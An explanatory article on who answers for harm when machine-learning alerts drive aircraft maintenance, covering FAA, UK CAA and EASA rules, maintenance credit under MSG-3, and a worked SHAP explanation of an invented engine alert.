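# Accountability for AI-driven aircraft maintenance alerts: explanations, human review and responsibility for harm

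## What a maintenance alert is and who answers for the aircraft

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data and a model to forecast a part's failure, so that engineers can inspect or replace the part beforehand. Airlines use it on engines, hydraulic systems and other equipment. The model gives a part a score, and the system sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold. An engineer then decides how to respond. Other people have already made decisions that affect the outcome. A manufacturer designed the sensor, an outside firm may have written the model, somebody chose the threshold, and a regulator may have approved the arrangement. If the part later fails in flight, it can be hard to establish whose decision was wrong.

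### Scheduled, condition-based and predictive maintenance

*From Aircraft Health Monitoring to Aircraft Health Management* (2023), a white paper from IATA, the airlines' trade association, begins its history of maintenance with mechanics who mostly fixed what had broken. Scheduled overhauls came later, based on the belief that more maintenance would make an aircraft more reliable. In the strictest form of scheduled maintenance, called hard time, a part has a limit in hours, flights or calendar days. When landing gear reaches its limit, for example, a workshop overhauls it whatever its condition. In a milder form, called on-condition maintenance, mechanics inspect a part at intervals against a physical standard and leave it on the aircraft if it passes.

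Fixed limits work best for parts that wear out with age, but many parts do not. IATA says about 89% of functional failures follow no age pattern, though that figure comes from aircraft types already in service by 1980. Shukla, Fan and Jennions, in *Opportunities for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Predictive Maintenance*, cite 82%. IATA also claims that up to 90% of scheduled tasks on aircraft systems end with nothing found. However, IATA represents airlines, which would save money by dropping such tasks. A check that finds nothing also still shows that the part works.

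In condition-based maintenance, mechanics act when measurements show that a part has deteriorated, rather than on a fixed schedule. Predictive maintenance adds a forecast of what will fail and when. The forecast depends on an interval between the first detectable sign of trouble and the loss of function, and the time left in that interval is the part's remaining useful life. If a part goes from first sign to failure within a single flight, mechanics have no time to act on an alert.

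Scheduled inspections and pilots' reports remain essential alongside the newer methods, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*. An alert can replace a required check only where the regulator has granted maintenance credit, which is permission to let monitoring replace or change the task.

### The path of one alert

The following example is invented, numbers included. An airline pays an analytics supplier to watch its engines. The supplier's model takes two measurements from each engine, the exhaust-gas temperature and the vibration, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The fleet average is 0.10. One morning an engine scores 0.70. The threshold is 0.60, so the system raises an alert, which goes to the airline's reviewer, the engineer who decides what happens next. (The gap between 0.70 and 0.10 is also 0.60. That is a coincidence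 and has nothing to do with the threshold.)

Military & Aerospace Electronics explains that a slight rise in engine vibration may not prompt any maintenance by itself, but when viewed alongside the records of similar aircraft, it can point to a part that needs inspection.

IATA divides the path from engine to mechanic into five stages: sense, acquire, transfer, analyse and act. Each stage has one lead party and depends on the work of at least one other. For example, the manufacturer has to build the vibration sensor into the aircraft, and the airline has to keep it working.

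The readings travel to the ground during the flight or after landing. *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), a non-binding document from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers this part of the chain. The FAA expects the manufacturer to set minimum sampling rates and work out how much missing data is tolerable. A model that receives no readings may raise no alert, so a reviewer may mistake a broken data link for a healthy engine. The FAA therefore expects airlines to have an alert for a break in the chain itself, and it warns that mechanics may have to fall back on the manual check.

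The model computes the score on the ground, usually on ordinary commercial computers. What the score means depends on how the developers built the model. One common kind grades how abnormal a machine's readings are compared with its own past or with a fleet of similar machines. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind in a position paper whose cases are road vehicles, metro trains, steel plants and wind farms, not aircraft. Such models mostly learn without examples labelled as failures. A score of 0.70 from one of them means that the engine's readings are unusual, not that the engine has a 70% chance of failing, and the engine may only have had an unusual flight.

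Someone has to choose the threshold for an alert. The FAA defines an alert level as a preset value of degradation that dates from the certification of the aircraft or system, and it notes that airlines commonly adjust it. For example, an airline might remove a brake with 5% of its wear remaining, when the manufacturer's level is 2%, to avoid a larger repair bill. A mechanic can measure brake wear at the wheel but can't check a value such as 0.60 by measuring the engine. The FAA warns that it may not be evident to technicians that an alert level has been crossed, so airlines may have to revise how they document the resulting work.

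Wherever the threshold is set, some alerts will be false (the engine is healthy) and some faults will be missed (the engine is failing but no alert comes). The FAA wants airlines without a formal surveillance programme of their own to report both confirmed faults that a certified system failed to detect and detected faults that a workshop could not confirm.

The reviewer then records a disposition: inspect, repair, keep watching or dismiss. Pashami and colleagues judge that the effectiveness of predictive maintenance depends much less on the accuracy of the alerts than on what people do in response. If the reviewer chooses to inspect, the airline sends a work order to a repair organisation, whose mechanics examine the engine, and a certifying engineer signs the release to service before the aircraft may fly. Under *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, a rule of the British regulator, the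 Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the engineer may sign only after verifying that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, with no known non-compliance that endangers flight safety. If the mechanics find a new defect, they must report it to whoever manages the aircraft's airworthiness and get agreement to fix it. Under the CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance*, the release certificate should also identify the person who issued it.

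That signature certifies only the work in the order. The UK CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* states that this does not necessarily mean the aircraft is airworthy. If the reviewer dismisses the alert, there is no work order, so no maintenance is done and the certifying engineer has nothing to sign. The most dangerous decision a reviewer can make, leaving a failing engine alone, therefore produces no release to service. An investigator would have to rely on whatever record the airline kept of that decision.

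### The parties and their ordinary duties

American and British rules both put the main duty on the airline. Section 121.363 of the US federal regulations makes each airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft and the performance of their maintenance. In Britain, an aircraft's owner is ordinarily responsible, but the UK CAA's *M.A.201 Responsibilities* places the duty on the operator when the operator is a licensed airline. The airline must then ensure that no flight takes place unless the aircraft is airworthy.

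A continuing airworthiness management organisation, or CAMO, does the day-to-day work. Under the UK CAA's *Appendix II to AMC1 CAMO.A.125(d)(3)*, its staff determine what maintenance an aircraft needs, when it is done, who does it and to what standard. A licensed British airline cannot hand this role to an independent company. Under the UK CAA's *AMC M.A.201(e)(2) Responsibilities*, the CAMO's approval is part of the airline's own operating certificate, so the two are legally the same organisation. The reviewer in the invented example works in the airline's CAMO.

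Manufacturers are involved earlier. The FAA expects the company that holds the design approval to analyse the monitoring system and its purpose, classify how critical the monitored part of the aircraft is, and set minimum standards for the data and its analysis. The company should also give the airline a way to read its own aircraft's data in engineering units. However, guidance on certifying such systems is scarce. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, attributes this to health monitoring being spread across several systems on the aircraft and often on the ground as well.

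The repair organisation, which may be the airline's own hangar or a contractor, answers for the tasks it performs, as does the individual who signs for them. The UK CAA's *Maintenance Standards*, a checklist for certifying engineers, opens with a reminder that they are responsible for the work they certify.

The analytics supplier has the least settled position. Airbus, Boeing and Embraer offer monitoring products, as do companies that did not build the aircraft, such as Honeywell and Lufthansa Technik. The UK CAA's *AMC M.A.711(a)(3) Privileges of the organisation* allows a CAMO to subcontract engine health monitoring. To keep ultimate responsibility, the CAMO must control the work through direct involvement, endorse the supplier's recommendations, or do both. The FAA also lets an airline contract out its monitoring programme but holds the airline ultimately responsible for it.

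The supplier's involvement therefore changes little on paper, but endorsing a recommendation provides little control if the person endorsing it cannot judge it. IATA says that data analysts without a maintenance licence now make more of the decision, and it does not think they necessarily need one. It also acknowledges that when work moves between manufacturer and airline, the transfer of regulatory responsibility "needs clarification". The FAA does require a mechanic's or repairman's certificate of anyone who relies solely on a credited monitoring system to judge that part of an aircraft is safe to fly. That requirement does not seem to cover an engineer who dismisses a purely advisory alert.

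Regulators approve organisations and programmes and carry out inspections, but this does not involve reviewing individual alerts. British airlines must give the CAA's authorised people access to facilities, aircraft and documents, including for subcontracted work. In the United States, any programme that uses monitoring to determine airworthiness needs FAA authorisation. The data behind those determinations must be available to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

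Airworthiness managers see weak points in the division of labour. The UK CAA's *CAMO Risks 2025* (2026) draws on a survey in which British-approved CAMOs picked their ten most relevant risks from a list of fifty. Control of subcontractors ranked fifth, cyber security and reliance on software 23rd, and poorly defined roles between the CAMO and other groups 30th. The ranking reflects managers' concerns rather than how often these problems cause harm, and the survey did not cover machine learning specifically. Still, an alert from an outside supplier's model involves all of these risks.

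### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Regulators often don't separate responsibility from accountability. The UK CAA describes the operator as "ultimately responsible and, therefore, accountable" for airworthiness. But one person can be responsible and another accountable. Suppose a mechanic leaves an oil cap loose and the engine loses its oil in flight. The mechanic is responsible, because the outcome is rightly attributed to that act. The head of maintenance is accountable, because he or she has to explain to the regulator how a loose cap got past the checks. If a court orders the airline to compensate the passengers, the airline is liable.

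With the invented engine, there may be no equivalent of the loose cap. Suppose the reviewer dismisses the 0.70 and the engine fails a week later. The reviewer made the last decision, but relied on a supplier's model, a threshold that someone else may have set, and data from a sensor that someone else maintained. Each of them may have done their job in the ordinary way. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when harm comes about through an automated system and no person seems rightly responsible for it.

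One proposed remedy is to add an explanation module, software that shows which inputs drove a model's output. SHAP, a widely used example, might show that vibration raised the invented engine's score more than temperature did. Shukla and colleagues argue that aircraft maintenance has a particular need for explanations that justify a model's output, and that research on them would help with compliance, transparency and trust. A stronger claim would be that such explanations, combined with a named engineer's review of each alert, let investigators trace a bad outcome to a person or an organisation.

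An investigator looking into the failed engine would need to know what the reviewer saw and why the reviewer dismissed the alert. The investigator would also need to distinguish poor judgement from a bad sensor, a badly trained model or a threshold set too high. It is unclear which type of explanation would help with this. Pashami and colleagues found no consensus among researchers or practitioners on what type of explanation is relevant to predictive maintenance.

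## Deciding how much an alert is allowed to decide

Somebody decides what an alert is allowed to change long before the invented engine scores 0.70. The airline may treat alerts as advice, on top of the maintenance it already has to do, or it may have permission to let monitoring replace some of that maintenance. The difference matters most when the model misses a fault. If alerts are only advice, a mechanic will still look at the part on a fixed date, but if monitoring has replaced that check, perhaps nobody will.

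### Advisory alerts and maintenance credit

An airline needs little permission to use alerts as advice. The FAA requires no authorisation for extra tasks that an airline sets itself, as long as they don't affect airworthiness. According to Rajamani, most existing health monitoring functions don't affect safety, so companies could introduce them for economic reasons without much regard to regulation.

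The FAA uses the term "maintenance credit" where monitoring is the sole source of information for judging airworthiness and for changing the interval or scope of maintenance. An airline is relying on monitoring alone when an engineer cancels an inspection because no alert came, but not when the engineer responds to an alert by sending a mechanic to look.

Rajamani gives an example from engine oil. Worn bearings shed metal into the oil, and magnetic chip detectors in the oil lines catch it. Mechanics might inspect those detectors every 100 flight hours. If the manufacturer adds a sensor that counts the debris continuously, it may decide that an inspection every 500 hours is enough. This is a hybrid task, because mechanics still inspect the detectors. If the manufacturer drops the inspection entirely, the monitoring is a full alternative.

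Suppose the new sensor misses debris that first appears at hour 120. Under the old schedule, a mechanic could find it at hour 200, 80 hours later. Under the hybrid task, the first chance to find it comes at hour 500, 380 hours after it appears. Under the full alternative, a mechanic has no such chance, and the next sign of trouble may be the bearing failing.

Accountability changes too. Under the old schedule, an investigator would start with the mechanic who inspected the detector at hour 200 and signed for it. With maintenance credit, there was no inspection at hour 200, so the investigator has to go back to the decision to lengthen the interval. The manufacturer proposed that change, regulators accepted it and the airline adopted it, possibly years earlier and for every aircraft of that type, without anyone making a separate decision about this engine.

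Replacing a mechanic's inspection with a sensor does not by itself create a responsibility gap. The sensor's approval leaves a longer paper trail than an inspection does, and the organisations behind it are easy to identify. But an investigator now has to judge whether it was reasonable to stop inspecting, rather than whether someone inspected properly. This depends on how good the evidence for the sensor was when it was approved.

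Credit also makes new evidence harder to get. The FAA's reporting scheme for missed faults depends on maintenance staff confirming faults that the system failed to detect. If staff inspect a fifth as often, they have fewer chances to find these faults, and the monitoring may appear to improve only because they are checking it less often. Rajamani considers what mechanics find when they take parts apart in the workshop to be the most direct way to validate the analysis. An airline needs those findings more once it has given up inspections.

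### The manufacturer's route through MSG-3

Credit usually starts with the aircraft's manufacturer. For each new type, the manufacturer, its main suppliers, other industry experts and regulators work out the scheduled maintenance using MSG-3, a method published by the trade association Airlines for America. They list the scheduled tasks in the Maintenance Review Board Report. The manufacturer combines this report with a separate list of mandatory limits, such as how long certain parts can be used, in a planning document from which each airline builds its own programme.

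Rajamani describes the analysis in three levels. At Level 1, the analysts take each way a system can fail to do its job and judge how severe the effects would be. At Level 2, they look at the causes and choose a task for each: lubrication, a check, an inspection, a restoration or a replacement. If no task can keep the aircraft safe, they recommend a redesign. At Level 3, the recent addition, they consider whether monitoring can replace the "classic" task from Level 2 or be combined with it in a hybrid.

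Level 3 comes from Issue Paper 180 of the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), the body where national regulators agree changes to the method. Analysts reach Level 3 only after choosing a classic task, so there is always an ordinary inspection to compare the monitoring with and to fall back on. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) reports that IATA, the airlines' trade association, thinks an airline must be able to opt out of a monitoring system. An airline can do so only if a classic task remains available.

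IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021), known as Issue Paper 197, keeps the rule that monitoring may replace only non-safety tasks. This rules out tasks in MSG-3 failure-effect categories 5 and 8, which cover evident and hidden failures that affect safety. Monitoring also may not replace a non-safety task if it covers a candidate certification maintenance requirement, which is a task that the aircraft's safety analysis has proposed to catch dangerous hidden failures.

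This excludes much of what people would most like to monitor. According to notes from a later IMRBPB meeting, the helicopter industry's working group saw little use for Issue Paper 180, mainly because most of the parts monitored on helicopters fall into categories 5 and 8. At that time regulators had not certified any helicopter monitoring system for credit. Yet helicopters have the oldest certification guidance. Meissner and colleagues point out that developers of helicopter monitoring have had guidelines, while those working on large aeroplanes have no equivalent. So guidance alone has not been enough to lead to credit.

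If the analysts class the invented engine's failure as a safety matter, it is fairly clear that this route does not allow a vibration score to replace the inspection that guards against that failure, however accurate the model is. The score can still prompt an additional inspection.

Issue Paper 197 also settled an argument over who certifies which parts of a monitoring system. The original text required the regulator's type certification staff, who approve aircraft designs, to certify the "associated system features" of any monitoring. Some participants took this to include ground equipment. Airbus proposed dividing the process at the point where data leave the aircraft. The manufacturer would identify the necessary parameters and alert criteria, and the regulator would check the on-board part. The airline's national authority would approve the ground equipment and methods, and the manufacturer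 would not have to help develop them.

Under Boeing's proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible for the aircraft, and the airline for the connection to the ground and the ground equipment, even where an outside company ran the network. The board found the two proposals consistent but too detailed, so it added "on-aircraft" before "system features" instead. Manufacturers can still put the longer versions in their own handbooks.

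Those words matter for machine learning because type certification covers the vibration sensor and the equipment that sends its readings, but the model that turns the readings into a score normally runs on the ground. Both manufacturers left that part to the airline and its national authority. The authority's inspectors may know the airline's maintenance organisation very well but have little experience judging trained models.

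The regulators differed over how large a change they were making. In the meeting notes of the IMRBPB (2022), the FAA's representative called health management a "huge philosophical change" in maintenance programmes. The representative of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the addition to MSG-3 as a first step, limited at that stage. A participant from the Chinese manufacturer COMAC doubted that current monitoring technology was ready for full use. Nine authorities voted to set up a working group on a successor method, MSG-4. Canada wanted to define the group's task first.

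### The airline's route through the FAA

In the United States, an airline needs an FAA authorisation called D302 to claim credit, even if a manufacturer's document allows it. D302 is an entry in the airline's operations specifications, which set out what the FAA permits it to do. The FAA explains the process in Advisory Circular 43-218, its 2022 document on health management systems, last updated in December 2025 with editorial changes only. The FAA requires an airline to meet the circular's main conditions before granting D302.

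The airline must first identify the fleet, and the manufacturer's documents must show that the FAA has approved the monitoring system on those aircraft for credit. The airline then gives its FAA oversight office at least 90 days' notice before it starts, so that the office has time to consult the certification staff and other specialists.

The submission must include information from the design approval holder on what the monitoring is for, how often data must arrive, how the airline should secure them, which analysis methods and computers are acceptable, and what to do about missing readings. The airline also names the department responsible, explains how an alert reaches people, describes how it keeps data and trains staff, and changes its maintenance manual so that an alert can trigger work. Staff should know whether they are using a system for credit or only as advice, because the absence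 of an alert means something different in each case.

The FAA also expects the ground equipment to meet accuracy and integrity requirements equivalent to those for the rest of the chain. This is slightly at odds with Airbus's position that a manufacturer need not be involved in the ground part. The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer sets a minimum standard and the airline shows that its equipment meets it. They are harder to reconcile if an independent supplier has built a model that the manufacturer has never examined. That supplier could still provide advisory alerts, but to receive credit for them the airline would need a design approval that covers the system, either from the original manufacturer or through a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing design.

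Similarly, an airline can make an alert threshold stricter, as in the earlier brake example. But it may relax an established threshold that underlies its approved programme only if the system is certified for credit, and it must use the FAA's procedure for changing maintenance intervals.

The FAA's circular and MSG-3 treat safety-related work differently. MSG-3 excludes safety tasks at Level 3. The FAA allows monitoring to fulfil a regulatory requirement, such as an airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition), but it then treats the related failure as critical by default, which brings stricter demands. The FAA does forbid using monitoring to replace a required inspection item, which is work so important that a second person has to inspect it.

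The FAA requires a personal certificate to judge one aircraft by credited data, but may not require one to lengthen an inspection interval across the whole fleet. Whoever lengthens the interval must still be trained but acts under the airline's certificate, so the decision that affects the most aircraft may have no individual's licence behind it.

The airline should have a procedure to protect its monitoring data from manipulation or loss after an accident. This would help an investigator recover the temperature and vibration readings, but might not be enough to reproduce the score. For that, the investigator would also need the model version that was running, the threshold in force and any explanation the reviewer saw. The FAA's circular does not list these items and has no requirement specific to machine learning.

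### What ARP7122 adds

Level 3 of MSG-3 assumes there is an old task to replace. But a manufacturer might design the oil-debris sensor into a new engine and never define a 100-hour inspection. Rajamani calls the benefit in that case an airworthiness credit, because there is no earlier workload to calculate a saving from.

SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries, addressed this case in May 2025 with a recommended practice, ARP7122. Rajamani, who is active in SAE's committees, summarises it as nine questions for the design team. One covers the justification for using monitoring at all, six cover the design and the measures that limit harm if the monitoring fails, and two cover documentation, upkeep and continued validation. The practice refers designers to existing standards for the detailed work, and Rajamani describes it as a roadmap rather than a set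 of prescriptions.

According to SAE International's summary, *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* does not answer the question "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?" or prescribe levels of assurance for hardware or software. The applicant and the regulator have to settle how critical the function is and what protection it needs. EASA's representative told the 2022 IMRBPB meeting that SAE's practice cannot change MSG-3 on its own. The board has to agree an amendment first.

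This flexibility is reasonable because a sensor for cabin lighting should not need the same proof as a sensor for engine bearings. But two applicants could follow the same practice and present quite different amounts of evidence. If a part later failed without an alert, the investigator would have no findings from the cancelled inspection to examine. The best evidence of whether the design was reasonable would be the record of what the applicant showed the regulator and why the regulator accepted it.

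### Boeing's three approved tasks

Maintenance credit for airliners is new. *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation* quotes IATA as writing in 2023 that regulators, airlines and manufacturers still did not recognise certified credit for health management. Boeing has since obtained approval for three tasks on the 787: monitoring tyre pressure, assessing brake wear and checking fuel filters.

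Boeing's *Predictive Maintenance Newsletter* presents this as the first solution of its kind with a regulator's approval. Boeing says it built the product on Issue Paper 180 and the FAA's circular, and its *maintenance optimization* claims approval from both the FAA and EASA. These claims come from the company selling the product. Boeing has offered the monitoring itself since the mid-2000s, and the new step was to put it into the Maintenance Review Board Report.

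Boeing does not publish how severe it judged a missed fault to be. Since MSG-3 restricts credit to non-safety tasks, the analysts presumably placed all three outside the safety categories. The possible consequences of a miss still deserve consideration.

If the system misses a slow leak, the tyre flexes more under load, heats up and may burst. One burst tyre is normally manageable because other tyres on the same leg can take the weight, though debris could hit the aircraft. A worn brake can absorb less heat, which matters most when a crew abandons a take-off at high speed, but the aircraft has other brakes. If a fuel filter is blocked, fuel usually bypasses it and the engine keeps running on dirtier fuel. Redundancy helps least here, because contaminated fuel from one source can reach both engines.

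A single miss is probably tolerable in each case, but several at once might not be. In Level 1 of MSG-3, analysts assess functional failures one at a time. A mechanic who checks tyre pressure carelessly usually affects one aircraft, whereas a wrong setting in the ground software could affect every 787 that an airline operates. An approval based only on the consequence of one flat tyre would overlook this risk, and Boeing's published account does not show whether the analysts considered it.

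The three tasks are also easier to approve because, unlike the invented engine's score, each concerns a physical condition that a mechanic can check on the aircraft. The approvals show that regulators will let remote monitoring replace some inspections, but they are weak evidence that regulators would let a machine-learning score do the same.

Boeing is using AI techniques, including machine learning, to develop alerts for air conditioning, pneumatic systems and flight controls, none of which is among the three approved tasks. The company acknowledges that the industry lacks standards for managing an alert from its creation to its retirement, and that companies often measure the performance of alerts too early or not at all. Anyone seeking credit for an AI-based alert would have to manage and measure it better than that. Meissner and colleagues also find that current uses of health monitoring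 are confined to non-critical tasks or to avoiding unplanned breakdowns.

### EASA's approach to machine learning

EASA is writing requirements specifically for machine learning. It sorts AI systems into three levels by how they divide work between person and machine. A Level 1 system assists a person by analysing information or supporting a decision. At Level 2, the person and the system work together, and the system may carry out some actions under the person's oversight. A Level 3 system acts with much less human involvement. The alert on the hypothetical engine belongs at Level 1 because the reviewer decides what to do about it.

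That classification does not depend on whether a scheduled inspection still backs up the alert. An advisory alert and a credited one could come from the same model, appear on the same screen and go to the same reviewer, so both would look like assistance. But with credit, the airline also leaves the part alone when there is no alert, and no reviewer takes part in that decision.

EASA's first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, is a draft for consultation, written partly to bring requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. In June 2026 the agency added Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which develops guidance on machine learning. Both texts cover explanation, human oversight and monitoring in service. In the 2024 edition of the concept paper, EASA wanted explanations that people could use to judge whether the system's output was appropriate. It also wanted developers to record enough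 data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

An explanation that helps an investigator reconstruct an alert may not help a reviewer judge whether the engine is failing. For example, a chart might show that vibration raised the engine's score, but a faulty vibration sensor could produce the same chart.

It is less clear how far these texts apply to a maintenance tool on the ground. EASA has considered such tools for some time, and the 2024 concept paper includes an example of a model that uses data on how an aircraft has been flown to determine when to inspect it for corrosion. But EASA planned its rules in two stages. NPA 2025-07 contains general specifications, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to the rules for particular fields of aviation. Whether an airline must apply the specifications to a supplier's model on a ground computer depends largely on that second proposal.

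In September 2026 EASA set out a principle that could exempt some tools from part of this work. A tool may not need qualification, which is separate proof that the tool itself is trustworthy, if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An airline might be tempted to argue that its reviewer does this by looking at every alert.

A routine glance at alerts is not full verification, because the reviewer sees only the engines that raised one. If the model gives a failing engine a score of 0.30, too low to raise an alert, the reviewer never sees it. The glance is also not independent if the reviewer looks at the same temperature and vibration readings that the model used, perhaps with a SHAP chart computed from the same model. A bad sensor could then distort the model's score, the chart and the reviewer's judgment together.

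A mechanic who puts a camera inside the engine has an independent source for verifying the alert on that engine, but full verification would also require somebody to examine the engines with low scores. Scheduled inspections do this at intervals, so an airline that uses alerts only as advice has a reasonable case for the exemption. The case is much weaker for an airline that has cancelled those inspections in return for maintenance credit. A hybrid task lies somewhere between, since the 500-hour inspection in Rajamani's example would still check whether the sensor was right not to raise an alert, but much later.

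## Explaining an alert with SHAP

When the invented engine scores 0.70, the reviewer can see that the score is above the 0.60 threshold, but not whether temperature, vibration or both raised it that far. An explanation module should show this. The usual method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). For *Explainable Predictive Maintenance: A Survey of Current Methods, Challenges and Opportunities*, Cummins, Sommers and colleagues searched the literature in June 2023 and reviewed 102 papers, in which SHAP was by far the most common method. They excluded another 34 papers that mentioned an explanation method but showed none of its output.

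### The Shapley formula

SHAP compares the engine's score with a reference score, called the baseline, and assigns a share of the difference to each input. It calculates the shares with a method from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who had contributed unequally. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the score is the payoff.

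Suppose the supplier reveals an engine's readings one at a time and works out the expected score after each. How much a reading changes the expected score can depend on which readings came before it, so the supplier repeats this in every possible order. A reading's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the expected score across all these orders.

Dogga, Sathyan and Cohen (2025), in *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework*, give a formula that amounts to this, in slightly different notation:

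$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input *i*, *F* is the full set of inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The expected score when only the inputs in *S* are known is *v*(*S*), so the square brackets hold the change that *i* makes when it joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. (An exclamation mark means a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.)

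SHAP software uses the same trained model for every group *S*. It fills in the unknown readings with values from other engines and averages the resulting scores. A strict calculation might need a separately trained model for each group.

The baseline is the expected score with no readings known. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) defines it as the model's average prediction over the data set, which for the invented engine is the fleet average of 0.10. If φ₀ stands for the baseline and *f*(*x*) for the engine's score, then

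$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

The SHAP values therefore always add up exactly to the difference between this score and the baseline. Researchers call this property local accuracy or additivity.

Somebody has to choose the baseline engines, and the choice affects every SHAP value. If the supplier averaged only over engines close to their next overhaul, the baseline might be 0.40. The SHAP values would then add up to 0.30 instead of 0.60, and the engine would look much less unusual, although its score would still be 0.70.

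### The calculation for the invented engine

With two inputs there are only four groups to consider:

| Readings known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Temperature only | 0.30 |
| Vibration only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

If the supplier reveals the temperature first, the expected score rises by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. Revealing the vibration then raises it by 0.40, to 0.70. In the opposite order, vibration adds 0.10 and temperature then adds 0.50.

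SHAP averages the contributions from the two orders, so temperature receives (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35 and vibration receives (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. These add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.70 and 0.10.

A chart of these values would show a longer bar for temperature than for vibration, but not that the alert required both readings. If the two effects added up, the score would be 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40. The other 0.30 comes from the combination, and the Shapley formula splits it equally, 0.15 to each input. So half of what the chart credits to the two separate readings comes from their combination. This could matter to a mechanic, because a hot engine that also vibrates may have a different fault from one that is only hot.

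Without the temperature reading, the score would fall by 0.50, from 0.70 to the 0.20 expected with vibration alone. A reviewer could also easily mistake temperature's SHAP value of 0.35 for the size of this fall, subtract it from 0.70 and expect a score of 0.35. With a threshold of 0.30, that reviewer would wrongly conclude that vibration alone was enough to raise the alert.

### TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP

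Each additional input doubles the number of groups. With 21 sensors there are more than two million, and running the model on all of them for every alert would be slow. Software therefore uses shortcuts, and the two best known are TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP.

TreeSHAP works on models built from decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the exhaust gas is hotter than a certain value. The algorithm tracks all the groups of inputs at once as it goes down each tree, so it does not have to run the model separately for each group. *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (2021), which predicts slippery runways rather than failing parts, uses TreeSHAP because it greatly reduces the computation needed for exact values.

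Exact values still depend on how the software treats an unknown reading. When only the temperature is known, it can average over the vibration readings that usually go with that temperature or over those of the whole fleet. If the two averages differ, the 0.30 in the table would change. The runway study describes its own explanations as true to the model rather than true to the data. An investigator would need to know which setting the supplier used.

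KernelSHAP works on any model. It samples groups of inputs, fills in the readings missing from each group with values from other engines, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, and the fitted weights are the estimated SHAP values. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) explains that how much a group counts in the fit depends on how many inputs it contains, on the idea that isolating an input reveals more about its contribution.

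Because KernelSHAP normally works from a sample, two runs on the same engine may not give exactly the same values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, regard this as a possible problem for safety-critical uses. An investigator who recomputes the values a year later may not get the chart that the reviewer saw.

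### SHAP in aerospace studies

Researchers have mostly tried explanation methods on simulated engines. In the survey by Cummins and colleagues, more than a dozen papers use C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines wearing out, and only two are listed under "aircraft". *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) describes FD001, the simplest part of C-MAPSS, as 100 training engines that run to failure and 100 test engines whose records stop before failure. All 200 engines operate at sea level and develop the same fault, in the high-pressure compressor.

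Dogga and colleagues trained a small neural network on FD001 to predict how many cycles an engine had left, capped at 125. Its error on the test data was about eight cycles. They used SHAP to rank the eighteen inputs, kept the top five, and checked whether those five were still enough to sort the engines into maintenance groups, from "great" down to "schedule" (50 cycles or fewer left).

The study concludes that the smaller set of sensors gives groups of similar quality with 70% less data. Its figures are less clear, since one measure of how well the groups matched fell from 0.36 to 0.30, while another fell only from 0.65 to 0.63. The study aimed to save money on sensors for old engines, so it did not test accountability. Using its results for that purpose could even make accountability harder. FD001 has only one kind of fault, so a sensor that would reveal a different fault may rank low.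 If an airline stopped maintaining that sensor, an investigator would lose its readings too.

KN, Perrusquia and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models for Trustworthy Aircraft Landing Gear Fault Diagnosis*, study a case closer to a maintenance alert. They simulated a landing gear's hydraulics under 370 failure scenarios covering pump failures, oil leaks, high temperatures and combinations of these, and added noise to the readings. One model fills in missing or corrupted readings. Another gives the probability of a fault, and a threshold turns that probability into an alert.

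The reported accuracy is 97.2%. The system caught 98.1% of faults, and 96.7% of its alerts were correct. About a fifth of the cases were faulty, so in a plain fault-or-no-fault test these rates would give an accuracy close to 99%. Perhaps the reported figures are averages over the types of fault.

In a worked example by KN and colleagues, hydraulic fluid about 15% hotter than normal adds 0.12 to the fault probability, and a slightly slow pump adds 0.08. LIME, another explanation method that fits a simple model around one case, also identified temperature and pump speed. KN and colleagues say that such explanations let engineers identify "exact root causes". But SHAP shows only which readings raised the probability, and a high temperature reading could come from a cause of pump wear, a result of it or a sensor error. KN and colleagues also expect models that can justify their conclusions to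 be more likely to meet future standards for trustworthiness and accountability. They report no test with engineers, and they acknowledge that the results still need checking on real aircraft or test rigs.

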